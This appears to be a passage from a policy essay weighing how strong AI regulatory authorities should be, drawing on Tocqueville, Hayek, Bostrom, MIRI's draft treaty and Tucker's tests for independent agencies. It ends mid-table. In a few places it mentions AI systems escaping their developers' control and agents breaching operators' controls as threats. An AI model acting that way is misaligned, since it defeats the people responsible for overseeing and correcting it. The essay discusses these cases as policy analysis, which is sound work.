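A vague term in a statute can meet several of these conditions. Suppose a law lets an authority restrict any model that poses a "catastrophic risk" but doesn't define the phrase. Officials start with models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and hardly anyone objects. They add cyberattacks because a model that could shut down hospitals might also kill many people. Then they add financial disruption because a long failure of the payment system would interrupt food supplies. A few years later, someone argues that a model able to mislead millions of voters could bring down a constitutional government, and officials begin reviewing political content. Each addition is sensibly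 linked to the one before it, just as courts were linked to police training. The legislature might never have voted for the last addition, but the drift model implies that it will stay if one chamber likes it.

The legislature would also get weak feedback on whether the restrictions work. After a year without a catastrophe, officials can credit the restrictions, and critics can say there was never much danger. The year is consistent with both claims, so it gives the legislature little reason to expand or narrow the mandate.

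California's legislature drew its frontier AI law more narrowly, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also listed the kinds of incident that count, including help with biological weapons and a model's escape from its developer's control. Officials can still argue about what is foreseeable, but they cannot add misleading political videos or gradual job losses without a new vote of the legislature. They would also need a vote to add any serious danger that legislators failed to foresee in 2025.

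## The case for keeping AI authorities weak or dispersed

California's definition does not cover dangers that legislators failed to foresee. People who want AI authorities weak or dispersed think that gap is usually safer than giving an official the discretion to fill it. They believe that agencies tend to grow, that this growth can end in domination, and that the people subject to it may then be unable to reverse it.

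### Mild despotism, planning and world government

In the 1840 volume of *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville expected despotism in democratic countries to be mild. He described an "immense and tutelary power" that looks after people's security, directs their industry and manages their main concerns. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it covers society with small, uniform rules, and people gradually stop running their own affairs. Tocqueville thought elections would not cure this, because people who have lost the habit of governing themselves choose their governors badly. He also thought control over small matters did more damage than control over great ones, because people meet it every day.

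But in the next chapter Tocqueville wrote that a democracy's government should be active and powerful, and that the aim was to keep it from abusing its strength. He proposed to do this by dividing power. Bodies of private citizens would take over part of the administration, voters would elect some officials, and private associations, newspapers and courts would protect individuals whom the government oppressed.

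*The Despotism of Democratic Nations* (1956), a magazine reprint of Tocqueville's chapter on mild despotism, opens with the economist Friedrich Hayek's advice to read it for its insight into the psychological effects of the welfare state. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek explained how discretion displaces law. Voters may agree that the government should plan the economy but disagree about the plan's goals. Parliament cannot settle thousands of such disagreements by majority vote, so it hands them to experts. The experts cannot follow general rules, because a decision such as how many pigs to raise depends on the year's conditions and on whose interests count for more. They decide case by case, so people can no longer tell from the law what the government will do to them.

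Hayek accepted strict regulation if it took the form of general rules. He thought a government could ban a poisonous substance or limit working hours without endangering a free economy. By that standard, a law against releasing any model that fails a published test is much less worrying than one that lets an official block any model they consider unsafe.

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the American economist Bryan Caplan worried about global tyranny. Totalitarian governments have so far been short-lived. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, and Deng Xiaoping relaxed Mao's system after Mao died. Caplan had argued at Econlib (2005) that such a regime lasts only if it can manage the succession, and that contact with free countries demoralises possible successors. A world government would have no free neighbours to demoralise its possible successors and no foreign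 army to defeat it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by its policies would have nowhere else to go.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is about 0.5% per century. He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remains. Caplan admitted that his estimates involved guesswork, and wrote at Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, put the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far less than 50% even if a world government existed. Because Caplan's estimates depend so heavily on the number of countries, they support opposition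 to a single global AI authority but give little reason to oppose a strong national one.

In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, the investor Peter Thiel accepted that nuclear weapons and AI are dangerous, but he thought people's default answer to such dangers was global government. A would-be tyrant, whom he called the Antichrist, could therefore win power by talking constantly about catastrophe, he argued. Douthat replied that a tyrant would also want the surveillance and military technology in which Thiel invests. Thiel's argument also depends on fear producing one government, and so far fear of AI has produced an office in Brussels, several state laws and a voluntary American programme, with no single authority over them.

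### What governments want from AI

Even a well-meant national authority may put other interests ahead of safety. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments will give too little weight to the risk of an AI catastrophe because most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after the next election. They have much stronger reasons, he argues, to build military AI and to protect organised groups such as copyright holders. He therefore expects government control to slow useful civilian products while the most dangerous uses go ahead. He cites the precedent of nuclear technology, where governments strictly regulated civilian power while racing one another to build weapons.

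Tabarrok also warns campaigners that they may lose control of a law after winning it. The American environmental movement won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Tabarrok says that oil and gas projects later got exemptions that solar and wind farms did not, and that the law now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels.

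*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a hypothetical safety employee at an AI company who has spent two months studying capabilities that worry her in a new model, without finding anything dangerous. Her manager orders her to drop the work and concentrate on getting the model approved, because outdated rules are holding it up over a small flaw in face recognition. In another story, the regulator lets large laboratories and defence contractors carry out huge computing runs but rejects a small group's harmless safety experiment. The essay does not present these illustrations as forecasts.

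One reader of Tabarrok's post asked why anyone should trust companies instead, given that companies focus on the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects the price their property will sell for. A retiring farmer who has exhausted the soil gets less for the farm. But this incentive covers only losses that fall on the owner. If a developer worth $500 billion releases a model that does $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose no more than $500 billion, so the share price will not reflect the rest of the damage. Tabarrok conceded that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, and said the question was whether governments could be relied on to improve them.

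The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, is more worried about governments that use AI than about AI itself. *Misalignment by design*, its two-part essay from 2026, argues that AI makes it much cheaper to monitor and classify millions of people. The second part treats subsidies and government purchasing as forms of regulation, because a government that pays for AI will try to shape it. It also warns that whoever controls data centres and electricity grids can use them as choke points. Officials could therefore gain a great deal of control over AI without any power to license a model.

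These are good reasons to restrict what governments do with AI, but abolishing an AI regulator would not do that. The army, the police and the tax office could still buy the technology. Restricting them would require laws on the government's own use of AI and a body independent enough to enforce those laws.

### Discretion and enforcement

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI developers. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* argued that such an agency would face a dilemma much like that of Hayek's planners. Detailed rules for AI research would soon be out of date, while a flexible standard would give officials enormous discretion. Officials would probably use that discretion to refuse licenses, since they are blamed for approving something harmful but not for blocking something useful. Established companies would also find the licensing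 process easier than start-ups would. The essay recommends relying instead on existing privacy law, liability for discrimination, and best practices suggested by the industry.

After the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) what a future authoritarian could do with phrases such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk". Officials might call a model manipulative for criticising the president's tariffs, a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk for refusing unconstitutional military orders. Patel expects people to get their information, and even their advice on how to vote, through AI. If he is right, an office with the power to apply these labels would have the everyday control over small matters that Tocqueville feared.

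Patel cites as a precedent the Patriot Act of 2001, which let investigators demand records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. The episode supports his point about vague terms, but after Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, a federal appeals court rejected the government's reading, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Better drafting would also help. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets fixed thresholds for casualties and damage, so officials would struggle to apply it to criticism of tariffs. Patel could answer that the government had already used older statutes unrelated to AI to pressure Anthropic. That is a fair warning about any broad power, but it also means that an authoritarian would have plenty of other tools even without an AI agency.

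Another objection is that controlling AI would require controlling nearly everybody. Brian Chau made it in From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a commentary on a 2023 paper that proposed regulating the most advanced models. The paper identified three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, deployed models are hard to keep safe, and models spread. Chau replied that these were other names for the freedom to innovate, to build on a model and to share it, so preventing them would mean suppressing those freedoms. Yet he conceded that the plan targeted AI and hardware companies and left ordinary users alone, which is far from the totalitarianism in his title.

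Chau's worry becomes more serious if dangerous models get cheaper to train. Suppose a model that could help someone make a biological weapon costs $100 million to train, and the cost halves every year. After ten years, it costs just under $100,000. An authority that once watched a few companies would have to watch thousands of laboratories and small businesses, or accept that it would miss some. Better defences against biological weapons could reduce the need for this surveillance, but they may not improve as fast as the cost of training falls.

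### No authority, a weak one or several

These arguments lead to different conclusions, and people often run them together.

CEI and Law & Liberty support having no AI authority at all and would leave AI to courts and ordinary law. Fraud and negligence would remain unlawful whether or not the wrongdoer used AI. They would forbid any new office with general power over AI, including the one Sanders and Casar propose. CEI also opposes federal funding that steers AI development.

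A weak authority could test models, require reports and publish what it learned. It could not approve models before deployment or suspend them without a hearing, and its statute would have to define its main terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supports much stronger measures, suggested a similar minimum in the discussion below Tabarrok's post, under which developers would tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. Patel would ban specific destructive uses such as cyberattacks and pass laws against government abuse of AI. He admits that having no regulation is unrealistic and that he does not know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a power-hungry leader.

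The conclusion that authority should be dispersed allows for several strong, competing authorities but rules out a monopoly, such as a world licensing body or a national office with sole authority over testing. It clearly rules out Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal, a single United Nations project for all research on human-level AI. Tocqueville's remedies and Caplan's estimates fit this conclusion best. CEI's support for competition among American states is similar in spirit, as is private governance, in which developers would choose among licensed private assessors.

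An argument for one of these conclusions may count against another. If ten agencies could each forbid a model for any reason they liked, power would be dispersed, but a developer would be subject to more official discretion than before, and Hayek's objection to such discretion would apply to all ten agencies.

### From growth to domination

Showing that an authority is likely to grow does not show that its growth will end in domination. Hayek had to address this problem because Britain and the Scandinavian countries expanded their governments after 1945 and remained free. In his 1956 foreword, he replied that the damage was a slow change in people's character, which might take a generation or two. Seventy years later, voters in those countries still remove governments. Either the change is much slower than Hayek thought, or something prevents it, perhaps the courts, newspapers and associations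 that Tocqueville recommended. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that totalitarians could capture global institutions created to control dangerous technologies, but does not present such outcomes as particularly likely.

People who hold this view can reply that even a small chance of tyranny matters if the tyranny would be permanent. How much it matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without regulation. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this point in the discussion of Tabarrok's post by contrasting people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% with people who put it above 80%. He thought the rules that would satisfy the second group carried a significant risk of totalitarianism or government incompetence.

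In a simple example, strict regulation removes a quarter of the risk of an AI catastrophe but adds five percentage points of risk of permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Two people who agree entirely about how agencies behave can still disagree about the regulation. Someone who puts the initial risk of catastrophe at 80% should accept it, because it removes 20 points of that risk, while someone who puts it at 10% should reject it, because it removes only 2.5.

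Another argument is that legislators should start with a weak authority because they can strengthen it later, whereas a strong one may be impossible to weaken. This is a good reason for caution where mistakes about AI can also be reversed, but no authority can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. A weak authority also may not stay weak. The hypothetical Model Testing Office began with forty staff and voluntary tests, and gained its powers after failures that it had little power to prevent.

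### Stopping a dangerous model

Dispersed authorities must also be able to stop a dangerous model, and whether they can depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose each of three authorities, judging independently, has an 80% chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. If one objection were enough to block a model, they would block 99.2% of dangerous models and 27.1% of safe ones. If two objections were required, they would block 89.6% of dangerous models and 2.8% of safe ones. If all three had to object, they would block 51.2% of dangerous models and 0.1% of safe ones.

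| Decision rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One authority decides alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of the three can stop it | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must object | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 51.2% | 0.1% |

Three authorities deciding by majority make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one, so dispersing power can make control more effective if each authority does its own tests. If all three rely on the same data from the developer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and most of the advantage disappears.

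Competition between countries is less favourable to dispersal. If a developer can release a downloadable model from any of three countries and users everywhere can copy it, all three authorities must object to stop it. The chance of stopping a dangerous model then falls to 51.2%, and it falls further if the developer moves to the most lenient country. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, accepts that a single government would make most of the largest risks easier to manage, with stable tyranny as the important exception.

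Opponents of central control argue that a real central authority would do much worse than an ideal one. A Law & Liberty article expects an international AI agency to be less successful than the International Atomic Energy Agency, because AI research is harder to verify than nuclear research. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes how an American ban could send researchers abroad, where they would continue under governments less interested in safety. Caplan argues more generally that people underrate inaction, since many problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be less harmful than the cure.

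Patel would also punish destructive uses of AI, and Law & Liberty points to another defence, AI systems that detect disinformation produced by other AI systems. Punishment may deter a company or an ordinary criminal, but it is less useful against a terrorist who expects to die or an AI system that escapes its operator's control. Law & Liberty doubted that AI would ever threaten humanity's existence, and argued that officials should wait to regulate such a threat until they understood how it might arise. By October 2026, American agencies were issuing guidance on AI agents that breach their operators' controls. This weakens the argument for waiting, because officials now have actual failures to study, though it does not prove that AI threatens humanity's existence.

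The case for dispersal also depends on how competitive the AI industry is. Patel expects many competing companies at every level, and says this is his main disagreement with people who want the government to take control. If only one organisation could build overwhelming military AI, he would no longer think it acceptable for that organisation to be a private company. He also admits that competition has a downside for liberty, since a government that wants to spy on its citizens can turn to whichever supplier agrees, or use a freely available model.

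Dario Amodei is less confident that competition will spread power widely. In August 2026, the investor David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei said that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing capacity, although he did not expect only one or a few companies to survive. He thought freely available models were only a partial remedy, since people still need computing capacity to run them. If he is right, keeping public authorities weak could leave considerable power with the companies that own the computers.

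## The case that too little authority is the greater danger

The companies that own the computers could also build an AI system that nobody can control. People who think too little authority is the greater danger expect one failure of this kind to do more harm than decades of bad administration. They add that such a failure could cause human extinction, which is irreversible, whereas voters can eventually replace a bad regulator.

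### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly by luck. A nuclear bomb, for example, needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and governments could not have kept such common materials out of people's hands.

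The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

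1. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If a weapon of mass destruction were easy to make, ordinary policing would not be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each attacked a different city and the police stopped 99% of them, more than 80 cities would still be destroyed. Bostrom concludes that the police would have to watch people closely enough to stop attacks during preparation. He imagines everyone wearing a necklace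 of cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", with software checking the recordings in real time. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

Surveillance of citizens does little to restrain governments. If a new weapon gave a large advantage to whichever state struck first, each state would have a reason to strike, even though all would be better off if none did. Bostrom thinks only strong global governance could reliably prevent this. He sees a similar problem in a race to build superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone less careful.

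Bostrom doubts that legislators would have time to strengthen a weak authority later, although its advocates argue that they always can. Both superpowers understood the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A surveillance system on the scale he describes would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning.

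Bostrom takes the risk of tyranny seriously. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one. Such a government, he adds, may also be more prone than a national one to drift away from the public interest. Building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it switched off would still create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests reducing that risk by requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the data. He also thinks a careful system built in a calm period might lower the risk of totalitarianism, if the alternative is a reckless one built after a disaster. He does not say whether the world should build these institutions. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and says the case for stronger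 authority is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

The necklace would be a response to weapons that anyone can make. Training the most capable AI models, however, still takes thousands of specialised chips, so for now an authority could watch data centres and leave almost everyone else alone. One of the main technical questions for anyone designing an AI authority is how long training will require this many chips.

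### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq

Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the standard agreement, a government declared its nuclear material and inspectors checked that none had gone missing. In Iraq, they visited the places that held declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year. The Agency could in principle request special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used that power to search for a secret site.

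After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, where the reactor had stood, in buildings that the inspectors did not enter. In November 1990 the inspectors correctly confirmed that all of Iraq's declared material was still there, but by then thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb programme that the inspections had missed.

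In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any site they chose. That June, one team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Within months, inspectors had found the main parts of Iraq's nuclear programme.

The Agency then changed its ordinary inspections. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. A state that accepts it must declare far more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of key equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. It must also admit inspectors looking for undeclared activity, usually with 24 hours' notice.

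The inspectors in Iraq did their job competently, but the job was too narrow because they checked only what the government chose to show them. The American voluntary programme for AI has the same weakness. A developer could submit every model it plans to release and keep a more dangerous one for its own use, and the official tests would find nothing wrong.

Iraq is a less clear example of what stronger inspectors can achieve, because their exceptional access after 1991 depended on a military defeat, sanctions and the threat of more bombing. When the Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, it had no such backing, and North Korea refused. The UN's special inspection team in Iraq was finally strong enough for its task, but it also became useful to one powerful member for another purpose. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the team to eavesdrop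 on the Iraqi government.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has drafted a much stronger system for governing AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI using present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, sets out the articles of an agreement that could stop such an AI from being built, possibly for decades. It revises *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The earlier text relied on a highly centralised international authority, whereas the newer one leaves most of the checking to the United States and China.

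Those two countries would form an Executive Council, which others might later join. The Council would appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them. Within 120 days, governments would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, in facilities open to inspection. The main powers and checks are as follows.

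| Power | How it would work | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of training | A ban above 10^24 computing operations; between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | Either Council member can veto changes to the thresholds |
| Emergency changes | The Director-General can change thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research at once if delay would be a security risk | The changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them |
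| Control of research | The Technical Body decides which AI research to monitor and which to prohibit; the United States and China interview researchers | Either Council member can veto changes; a researcher's home state may oversee the interview |
| Challenge inspections | A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours | The whole Council must agree; the inspected country helps choose the inspectors; at most 20 a year in one country |
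| Force | As a last resort, a member state may sabotage or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence | The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the Council reviews it |

The Technical Body would have wide scope and considerable discretion, but its head could not easily build an independent power base. The Council sets the Body's budget and can veto its decisions, and emergency changes expire automatically after thirty days.

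The Council itself faces much weaker checks. Because it acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection on its territory. On a natural reading of the text, either could also block a finding that its use of force was unjustified. Other members may suggest amendments, but the Council can adopt amendments without their consent. A scientist whose field becomes prohibited could ask the Technical Body to reconsider, but only governments can start the formal dispute procedure. The agreement therefore protects better against ambitious officials than against the two governments that control them.

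The research restrictions are the part of the agreement most likely to alarm anyone worried about domination, since governments would have to stop scientists from publishing or teaching prohibited work. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but argue that without them, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the agreement requires approval. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict a field in which, by their estimate, thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. This is a serious answer to the objection that controlling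 AI means controlling everybody, but it works only if the restrictions stop most algorithmic progress.

They concede that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argue that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They recommend narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries to reduce the danger from the agreement itself.

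That reply assumes that somebody would be able to control a superintelligence. MIRI's main argument is that nobody yet knows how, so the likely result is human extinction rather than rule by anyone. The two arguments are compatible because they cover different possible futures, but a reader who rejects both assumptions has little reason to accept the agreement's powers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's case into separate claims and finds that the book's argument for the danger is much fuller than its argument that a treaty is the best response or that one should be enacted now.

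Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed a cabinet-level agency in 2026 based on a similar judgement about the danger, but a national agency can stop only its own country's developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. Six months could be valuable if developers used it to fix a known fault or the United States used it to negotiate. Otherwise, it would be a weak reason to create a permanent and very powerful agency.

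### The fear of tyranny

In their 2009 paper "Tyrannophobia", the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that Americans worry too much about dictatorship. Americans have feared a dictator since the founding of the republic and have never had one. Posner and Vermeule thought that other things, rather than this fear, had probably prevented dictatorship, and that the fear mostly does harm. Wikipedia's article *Tyrannophobia* summarises their view of the fear as an irrational attitude that obstructs needed institutional reform. Their paper is mainly about presidents, but if they are right, legislators may also be leaving AI authorities too weak in order to prevent something that was never likely.

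Their case depends on comparing countries. Britain has remained a democracy without an American-style separation of powers, while several Latin American countries copied much of the American constitution and still fell to dictators. Wealth seems to matter more to a democracy's survival than constitutional design. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975, which was about $6,000 in 1985 prices. The United States was already richer than that in 1950.

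Later research partly supports them. The *Journal of Democracy* article *Debate: Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, concludes that economic development still protects multiparty politics and that democracies have survived backsliding more often than they have broken down after it.

Huq and Ginsburg (2018) call slow "retrogression" toward authoritarian rule a clear and present danger in the United States, and consider a rapid collapse much less likely. They judge the constitution's safeguards against retrogression to be weak, and expect the outcome to depend more on political leaders and popular resistance. This creates a difficulty for Posner and Vermeule, because people who do not fear tyranny have less reason to resist it, so even an exaggerated fear could be useful.

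The comparative evidence also tracks whether democracies survive, which is different from whether they avoid administrative domination. A country can hold competitive elections while one of its agencies has power that the people under it cannot contest. An international authority would not even have an electorate of its own. The record of wealthy democracies is a good reason to think a national AI regulator would not by itself end democracy, but it is much weaker evidence about a body run jointly by the United States and China.

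### Comparing the two risks

Simple arithmetic shows what each side has to believe. Suppose a strong authority would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, and that domination by the authority would be half as bad as the catastrophe. A 2% chance of domination would then cancel out the 1-point reduction, so the authority is worth having only if its chance of causing domination is lower than that.

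If the authority has a 3% chance of causing domination, it does more harm than good. Now suppose written limits lower that chance to 1% but also make the authority less effective, so that it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 15% instead of 20%.

| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chance of catastrophe | 5% | 5% |
| Share of that risk removed | 20% | 15% |
| Benefit, in percentage points | 1.00 | 0.75 |
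| Chance of causing domination | 3% | 1% |
| Cost, at half the weight | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Net result | −0.50 | +0.25 |

The limits reduce the safety benefit by a quarter but cut the domination risk by two-thirds, which turns a net loss of 0.5 points into a net gain of 0.25.

The best choice depends on the initial chance of catastrophe. If the other numbers stay the same, a person who puts that chance below about 3.3% should want neither authority. The limited authority is better between 3.3% and 20%, and the unlimited one is better above 20%, where its extra safety outweighs its extra danger.

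The calculation also leaves out the risk of domination by anyone other than the authority. Suppose the authority without limits would remove a 2% chance that a developer came to dominate everyone. It would then add a net 1 point to the risk of domination instead of 3, and its loss of 0.5 would become a gain of 0.5. MIRI's reply about authoritarianism rests on this arithmetic, which is why a fair comparison has to count private power too.

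Most of these inputs are hard to estimate well, and estimates of the initial risk vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. They also quote estimates of 20% from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei. These are informed judgements, since no similar technology exists from which to calculate a frequency. The share of the risk that an authority would remove is even harder to estimate, because it depends on whether developers abroad would carry on and whether inspectors would find models that companies hide.

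The history of other agencies gives some evidence of how likely domination is and how much legal limits reduce that likelihood, though none of those agencies could use advanced AI. In the example, limited authority is worthwhile only if the limits bring the chance of domination below 1.5%, so it matters a great deal whether they hold in practice.

The weight given to domination is partly a moral judgement, which more data would not settle. It also depends on how long the domination would last. A regime that fell after thirty years would leave survivors who could rebuild, but one that lasted forever might be as bad as the catastrophe. If domination and catastrophe are weighted equally, even the limited authority in the example produces a net loss of 0.25 points.

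## The case for a strong authority with limits written into it

In that example, limits turned a harmful authority into a worthwhile one, but the limits were only numbers. Anyone who wants a strong AI authority with limits written into its founding law has to say what the law would contain. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, gives a detailed list of conditions for central banks and other regulators in *Unelected Power* (2018), a book about when a democracy should give power to officials whom voters cannot remove.

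### Tucker's tests

Tucker's conditions apply to independent agencies, by which he means agencies that control their own policy instruments, have leaders with secure jobs, and do not need yearly approval for their budgets. He thinks expertise alone is a poor reason to create one, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. A better reason is that politicians find some promises hard to keep. A government that has promised low inflation is tempted to cut interest rates before an election, so many countries leave that decision to a central bank. An AI authority could solve a similar problem. A president might want an American company's model on sale before an election whatever the tests show, or want to hold back a company that supports the other party.

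Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Tucker's seven conditions for insulating an agency from daily politics. He would also require wide public debate first. An AI authority would meet some of the conditions but not others.

| Tucker's condition | Could an AI authority meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Partly. A statute can define the harm, but nobody can measure how much a decision reduces its probability |
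| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | The cost is major, but people disagree about how much delay to accept |
| Politicians have trouble committing themselves to a settled policy | Yes |
| The instruments should work, and experts exist outside the agency | Outside experts exist, but the tests are immature |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Only with a narrow mandate |
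| The legislature can oversee both the agency and the policy | Only if legislators can see the test results |
| Public esteem can hold officials to the goal | Possibly, though AI companies can offer them far higher pay |

The first condition is difficult because the authority's job would be to prevent rare disasters, and a year without one proves little. Tucker faced the same problem in financial regulation and proposed that politicians approve a standard of resilience for how well the financial system must keep working under stress. A legislature could do something similar for AI by requiring a model's safeguards to withstand a skilled team of attackers for a stated number of hours. Officials could test that, but they could not be sure the test resembled a real attack. In its framework for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) called the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "young".

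Tucker also wants legislators to rank an agency's goals. The American securities regulator has to protect investors, keep markets orderly and help companies raise capital, and no statute ranks the three. A new chair can therefore change the agency's policy by giving priority to a different goal. An AI law that required one authority to protect the public and promote American leadership, without ranking the two goals, would give the authority's head the same freedom.

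Secrecy makes the sixth condition hard to meet. Bank supervisors say they cannot publish how sound a bank is, so legislators discover bad supervision only after a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values. The classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 have the same problem, though a committee of legislators with security clearances could see the results. Legislators would also have to act on what they learned. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, says they should plan the monitoring in advance and object publicly when an agency fails.

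It is not always clear what the ban on large value choices covers. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker concedes that no neat line separates politics from administration, and that only politics can decide where to draw it. Deciding how much risk of mass death to accept in return for faster medical research is plainly a value choice. Judging whether a test shows that a model exceeds the accepted risk is mostly technical, but officials who choose the test can change the answer.

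If an agency cannot meet the conditions, Tucker would leave the decision to elected politicians. For example, independent testers could publish their findings on a model, and a minister could decide whether to block it. Voters could punish a minister who decided badly, but the minister would have a strong political interest in how the power was used.

Tucker also says that an agency should publish the principles on which it will use its discretion, and that a committee of equal members should vote on its decisions. The members should serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to appoint them alone. The agency should not bring criminal prosecutions or impose ruinous fines. This rule would exclude the "corporate death penalty" that Sanders and Casar propose if their agency could impose it by itself. Tucker wants the law to settle in advance how elected politicians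 would extend the agency's powers in an emergency. In the invented country, parliament voted for the Model Testing Office's emergency power only after the attack on the payment network, when legislators had the least time to think about limits.

### Four designs from 2026

Dario Amodei proposed a federal power to block dangerous models in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Sunstein listed sixteen design notes for a new agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (September 2026) and called them preliminary and tentative. In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argued that governments should build up their capacity now and regulate lightly until they know more. The fourth design is private governance, in which competing private bodies assess developers under public supervision. It draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's work, and the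 policy writer Dean Ball defended it in *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional.

| Design | Power | Limit | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
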